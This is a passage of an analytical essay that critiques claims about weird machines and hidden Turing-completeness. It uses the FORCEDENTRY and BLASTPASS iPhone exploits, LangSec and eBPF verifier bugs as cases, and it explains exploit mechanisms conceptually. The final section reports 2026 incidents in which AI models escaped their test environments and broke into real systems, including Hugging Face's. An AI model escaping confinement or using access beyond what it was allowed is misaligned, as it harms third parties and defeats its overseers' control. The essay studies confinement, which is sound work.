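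Their own definition also has odd results. If the source language assumes unlimited memory, making the real program run out of memory counts as an exploit. But an attack that prints a password written into the source code does not, because a different source program could have printed the same text by coincidence. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge the password problem and offer a variant that counts such attacks as exploits, but it also counts some of the harmless tricks.

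A system can be Turing-complete by design and also contain a weird machine. Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers*, found one in a universal Turing machine that Marvin Minsky published in 1967. The machine's tape holds the program to simulate and, to its left, the user's input, which should consist of 0s and 1s. The machine temporarily changes some 0s and 1s into As and Bs to keep its place. Johnson wrote an input that already contained As and Bs. These letters make the head move too far left, and after two cycles the machine is running a program hidden in the input. In the demonstration, a machine that should have counted in binary wiped its input instead.

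Minsky's machine could already compute anything computable, so the flaw adds no computing power, but it does let the user choose the program as well as the data. Johnson says the flaw has no practical consequences and that one fix would be to check the input for unexpected symbols. He suggests that even very simple computers may be prone to such flaws, but a single machine that nobody designed to be secure is weak evidence for that.

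*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, August 2026) makes a much larger claim about computing power. It studies TLS, the protocol that protects most internet traffic. The researchers wrote a server that should release private data only over strongly encrypted connections but checks the strength just once. Their attacker connects with strong encryption, renegotiates the same connection down to a weaker kind, and still receives the data. The test used a version of the OpenSSL library that no longer gets security updates.

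Collins and colleagues also argue that TLS software is Turing-complete if it offers memory, arithmetic, branching and repetition. They admit that their proof is a sketch, since it lists these ingredients without encoding a Turing machine in them. The memory in their demonstration is a record attached to each connection, and they don't show how it could serve as an extendable tape. The attack doesn't need Turing-completeness anyway, because it relies on a single out-of-date approval. They apply the same argument to their own program for detecting the attack, and conclude that Turing-completeness doesn't indicate whether software behaves correctly.

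### Branwen on "unseeing"

Branwen builds on Dullien's paper in a companion essay, *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. He thinks people find weird machines and hidden Turing-completeness through the same habit of mind, which he calls the hacker mindset. Most people see a system in terms of its abstractions, such as passwords and lists. A hacker learns to "unsee" these and asks what else the underlying parts could do. Dullien's attacker does this by treating the server's memory as a row of numbers, any of which might serve as a password or a pointer. Branwen also finds this habit outside computing, for example in a burglar who couldn't get through a guarded hotel door, so he cut a hole in the wall from the next suite.

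This is a good account of how people look for such things, but Branwen makes the stronger claim that back doors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because a property like permission doesn't exist at the level of bits. The array server is a counterexample, at least within Dullien's game. Its bits don't contain permission any more than the linked-list server's do, yet an attacker who flips one bit gains almost nothing. The array server didn't take careful engineering either, since it was the simpler of the two designs.

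## Whether hidden computation makes software hard to confine

In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Branwen's warning about security depends on three premises:

1. Complex systems usually turn out to be programmable unless somebody prevents it.
2. A hidden computer lets an attacker do more than the same flaw would allow without it.
3. Designers have to build limits in from the start, because adding them later is hard.

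### How common hidden computers are

Dullien dislikes how people use the term "Turing-complete", but he accepts something close to the first premise. In *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing* (2018), he writes that Turing-completeness "arises really quickly". In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues give the example of the database language SQL, which became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries.

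Branwen adds the case of roff, an old tool for formatting documents. Forty-three years after the first version of roff, an automated tester found that the search-and-replace rules in OpenBSD's version could send it into an endless loop. An endless loop doesn't prove Turing-completeness, but the case shows how long such behaviour can go unnoticed.

The catalogue can't show how common hidden computation is, because it records successes. Someone who tries and fails to build a computer out of a file format has little to publish. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to choose the systems in advance, such as every file format a phone can open, and report the result for each. Branwen mentions a few near misses, such as JPEG XL and Presburger arithmetic, but gives no count.

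A 2020 Hacker News discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* includes a tentative negative result, a kind that tends to go unreported. One commenter had been studying pickle, a Python storage format whose files are instructions for a small virtual machine. Pickle files can normally call any Python function. The commenter suspected that without this ability the format is not Turing-complete, because it has a stack but no branches or loops.

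Branwen also says it is hard to write a useful system that isn't Turing-complete. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, is a counterexample. It consists of values and nested lists, and a finite-state machine with one stack can parse it. Branwen could reply that JSON isn't complex enough to count, but he never says how complex a system has to be. If every system that can't be programmed is either too simple or "carefully engineered", no example could refute him. Some of the engineering isn't very careful either. He notes that certain font engines just limit the depth of their substitution rules.

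The catalogue establishes that people are bad at guessing which systems can compute. That is a good reason to check a system that replaces text or updates cells according to their neighbours, but it doesn't establish how likely such a system is to be able to compute.

### What computation adds to an attack

In the 2020 version of the essay, Branwen warned that a program inserted into another program could "interfere with or take over its host". A commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that Turing-completeness doesn't allow a system to use the internet, write to a disk or start other programs. Another commenter gave the example of Notepad++, a text editor in which a series of search-and-replace commands can run any program. Such a program can only turn text into other text. Dullien repeated his objection in the thread, and Branwen has since dropped the phrase about taking over the host.

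One reply in Branwen's defence was that the program under attack often already has access to private data and the internet, so running arbitrary code inside it may be the attacker's last step. This is true of much real software, but the access comes from permissions somebody gave the program, and the attacker's computation only uses them.

The current essay has a better argument. Many flaws would be hard to exploit blindly, but an inserted program can work out what to do and "succeed each time". The best test of this is FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that required no action from the victim. Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, captured a copy aimed at a Saudi activist and attributed it to NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021, and Beer and Groß, of Google's security team Project Zero, published an analysis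 later that year.

The attack arrived as an iMessage attachment labelled as a GIF. The file was really a PDF, and Apple's software ignored the label and opened it as one. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of each letter shape and drawing it wherever a similar shape occurs. It can then correct each drawn copy by combining its pixels with a stored pattern, using logical operations such as AND and XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). These corrections can also read pixels already on the page, so the output of one operation can become the input of another.

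On an ordinary page, this is just a way of drawing. A memory error in Apple's decoder let the attackers use the drawing commands to read and change memory beyond the page. They still had to find the right places in that memory, and the decoder has no scripting language for calculating them. So they built the calculations from more than 70,000 drawing commands, each acting as a logic gate on single bits. Together the gates formed a small computer with registers, an adder and a comparator, which the attackers used to search memory and do arithmetic.

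In their second analysis, Beer and Groß found that the gates only made the phone evaluate an expression hidden in the file. They didn't defeat the sandbox. The expression was written in a small language that Apple provides for filtering data. Until 2007 this language had only five extra functions, such as sum and average, but Apple then extended it to call methods throughout the phone's software. Once the expression ran, the attackers used logic flaws in how one process passes objects to another, with no further memory errors. These expressions were dangerous because of the methods they could call. A language that can only delete a file could do more damage than a Turing-complete language that can only edit text, even though it can compute almost nothing.

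FORCEDENTRY therefore supports Branwen's claim that computation can make a flaw usable, but it doesn't show that the computation has to be Turing-complete. Beer and Groß call JBIG2 Turing-complete because its operations can form a NAND gate, from which one can build every other gate. But the decoder goes through the commands once, in order, so 70,000 of them amount to a fixed circuit. Such a circuit can search only as much memory as its designer has provided gates for, which was enough for the attackers.

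Two years later, BLASTPASS, another iMessage attack on iPhones that Citizen Lab attributed to NSO, did not use such a computer. It exploited a memory error in the decoder for WebP, a newer image format that also transforms pixels in several steps. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer writes that he expected to find another weird machine made of image commands and was "completely wrong". The compressed image was only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of them needed to trigger the error. The decoder also stopped soon after the error, so it couldn't have run thousands of further commands.

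iPhones randomise where software is placed in memory, but the attackers didn't need to calculate addresses on the phone because their file already contained ones that matched the target's layout. Beer suspects that a separate attack had leaked the layout, possibly through Apple's home-automation system. By Dullien's definition, BLASTPASS still programs a weird machine, since it makes corrupted software carry out the attackers' instructions. However, Beer didn't find a general-purpose computer built out of an image format. Both attacks depended on information about the phone's memory, which attackers can get without computing on the phone.

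Branwen also argues that a hidden program can do harm without leaving its sandbox. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. JavaScript on a web page could use this to obtain passwords while staying inside the browser. But JavaScript was designed as a programming language, so this example shows the danger of running a stranger's program more than that of a hidden computer.

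Spectre fits Branwen's thesis better. This family of attacks exploits work that processors do in advance and discard if it isn't needed. He writes that the weakness persisted for decades, even though experts were examining the processors closely, because nobody thought of this discarded work as something an attacker could program.

A hidden loop that never finishes can also tie up a machine, but formats without loops can do similar harm. Commenters in the Hacker News thread mentioned ZIP bombs, small archives that expand to an enormous size. The usual defence is to limit the time and memory a task may use, which works whether or not the input language is Turing-complete.

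### Building limits in

Branwen concludes that secure systems "have to be built by construction", and he cites work on language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which offers a way to do this. Sassaman and colleagues treat the valid inputs to a program as a language and the code that checks them as a machine for recognising it. Simple languages need only a finite-state machine, and nested structures need a stack as well. For the most complex languages, no algorithm can correctly accept or reject every input, so the code probably won't check exactly what its programmers believe it does, and attackers can exploit the difference.

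Sassaman and colleagues call their first rule "Starve the Turing Beast". A designer should choose the weakest input language that will do the job and treat any extra computing power as a privilege, like permission to read a file. To protect databases from SQL injection, for example, they would give each application a small subset of SQL and automatically generate a parser for it. Their other rule is that programs exchanging messages must interpret them in the same way. If the message language is too complex, no algorithm can determine whether two parsers always agree.

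They illustrate the second rule with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate listed an attacker's site followed by two banks, the OpenSSL library read only the first name, while Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks. An attacker could therefore pass a check on their own site's name and then impersonate a bank.

The advice is sensible, but the theory behind it explains less than Sassaman and colleagues suggest. A browser can always determine whether a piece of JavaScript is grammatical, even though they say that a Turing-complete input language makes validation hopeless. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining what the script will do. Undecidability didn't cause the certificate parsers to disagree either. Programmers had written them by hand and had handled a list of names differently, which could happen with a much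 simpler format. Sassaman and colleagues also concede that a correct parser lacks "the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

In response to FORCEDENTRY, Apple reduced the number of image formats a message could reach and moved GIF decoding into a stricter sandbox called BlastDoor. It also restricted the expression language. Beer and Groß describe this restriction as a cut in "computational power", but their examples are bans on operations such as creating and destroying objects, which suggests that much of what Apple removed was access rather than computational power.

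These fixes offer some support for Branwen's view that limits are hard to add later. In 2023 the BLASTPASS attackers again used a misleading file name to reach an image decoder that should have been inaccessible, and again used Apple's expression language after breaking in. Beer thinks isolating processes adds steps for an attacker but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of code that a stranger's message can reach. He wants that code reduced first. The difficulty he describes comes from the amount of exposed code, which could be just as large if none of the formats were Turing-complete.

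#### A restricted language in Linux

The eBPF system in Linux takes an approach close to the one LangSec recommends. It lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as monitoring network traffic. Before anything runs, a verifier is meant to reject any program that uses memory unsafely or could run forever on some input. eBPF is therefore deliberately weaker than a Turing-complete language.

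The verifier accepts some unsafe programs and rejects some safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program fills an 800-byte buffer in two steps. If the first step writes u bytes, the second starts at position u and writes at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past the end of the buffer. But the verifier tracks u and the size of the second write separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It calculates that their sum could be as high as 1,600 and rejects the program.

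The eBPF verifier also accepts some unsafe programs, which is why *BeePL* (2025) calls it "limited and unsound". New cases are still turning up. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes a flaw that can make the verifier wrongly treat two situations as equivalent and skip checking one. Red Hat rates the flaw moderate because its version of Linux lets only the administrator load eBPF programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* describes a similar error.

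A research system called BCF lets the kernel accept outside proofs for safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject. Let P be the condition that a program has reached a certain point, and C the condition that the safety check holds there. The kernel requires a proof that P ∧ ¬C is impossible, meaning that the program can't reach that point and fail the check. Anyone could send a false proof, so the kernel checks each one with about 5,000 lines of C code.

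Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that code. Some proof steps went unchecked, and others used invalid rules of algebra. With a forged proof, they could get an unsafe program past the safety check.

They then wrote a replacement, Keel, in a small subset of C and proved it correct with the proof assistant Lean. Keel never misuses memory, finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, and accepts a proof only if P ∧ ¬C is impossible. It rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. The guarantee still depends on the verifier producing the right condition and the compiler translating Keel correctly.

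This result weakens the third premise. Branwen writes that allowing Turing-completeness means giving up "all sorts of provability properties", but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from writing one particular program with a proof about it. In this case, the checking around a restricted language was the weak point, and the repair was an ordinary program with a proof. Software still needs limits, but they can come from a proof or a simple design, as with Dullien's flat-array server.

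Even a perfect verifier would leave many problems unsolved. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gathered eBPF vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated test reports and public databases. The largest share arose after verification, while accepted programs were running and using the kernel's own functions and data. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug in eBPF programs that the verifier accepts, eight of which developers have now fixed. One leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory for each file name it handled, which a guarantee that the program will finish does not prevent.

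### AI systems in test environments

Branwen mentions AI only once in his argument, when he says that our surprise at these examples reveals a "lack of imagination and understanding of computers, computer security, and AI". He doesn't develop the point, though his website lists the essay under its *‘AI safety’ tag*. In 2026 several AI models got out of their test environments, for different reasons. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from a case at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers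 had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports an incident closer to Branwen's concern. Its models had no direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is evidence that a capable program can be hard to confine, but not that hidden computers are the reason, because the models could already run programs and the flaw only gave them access.
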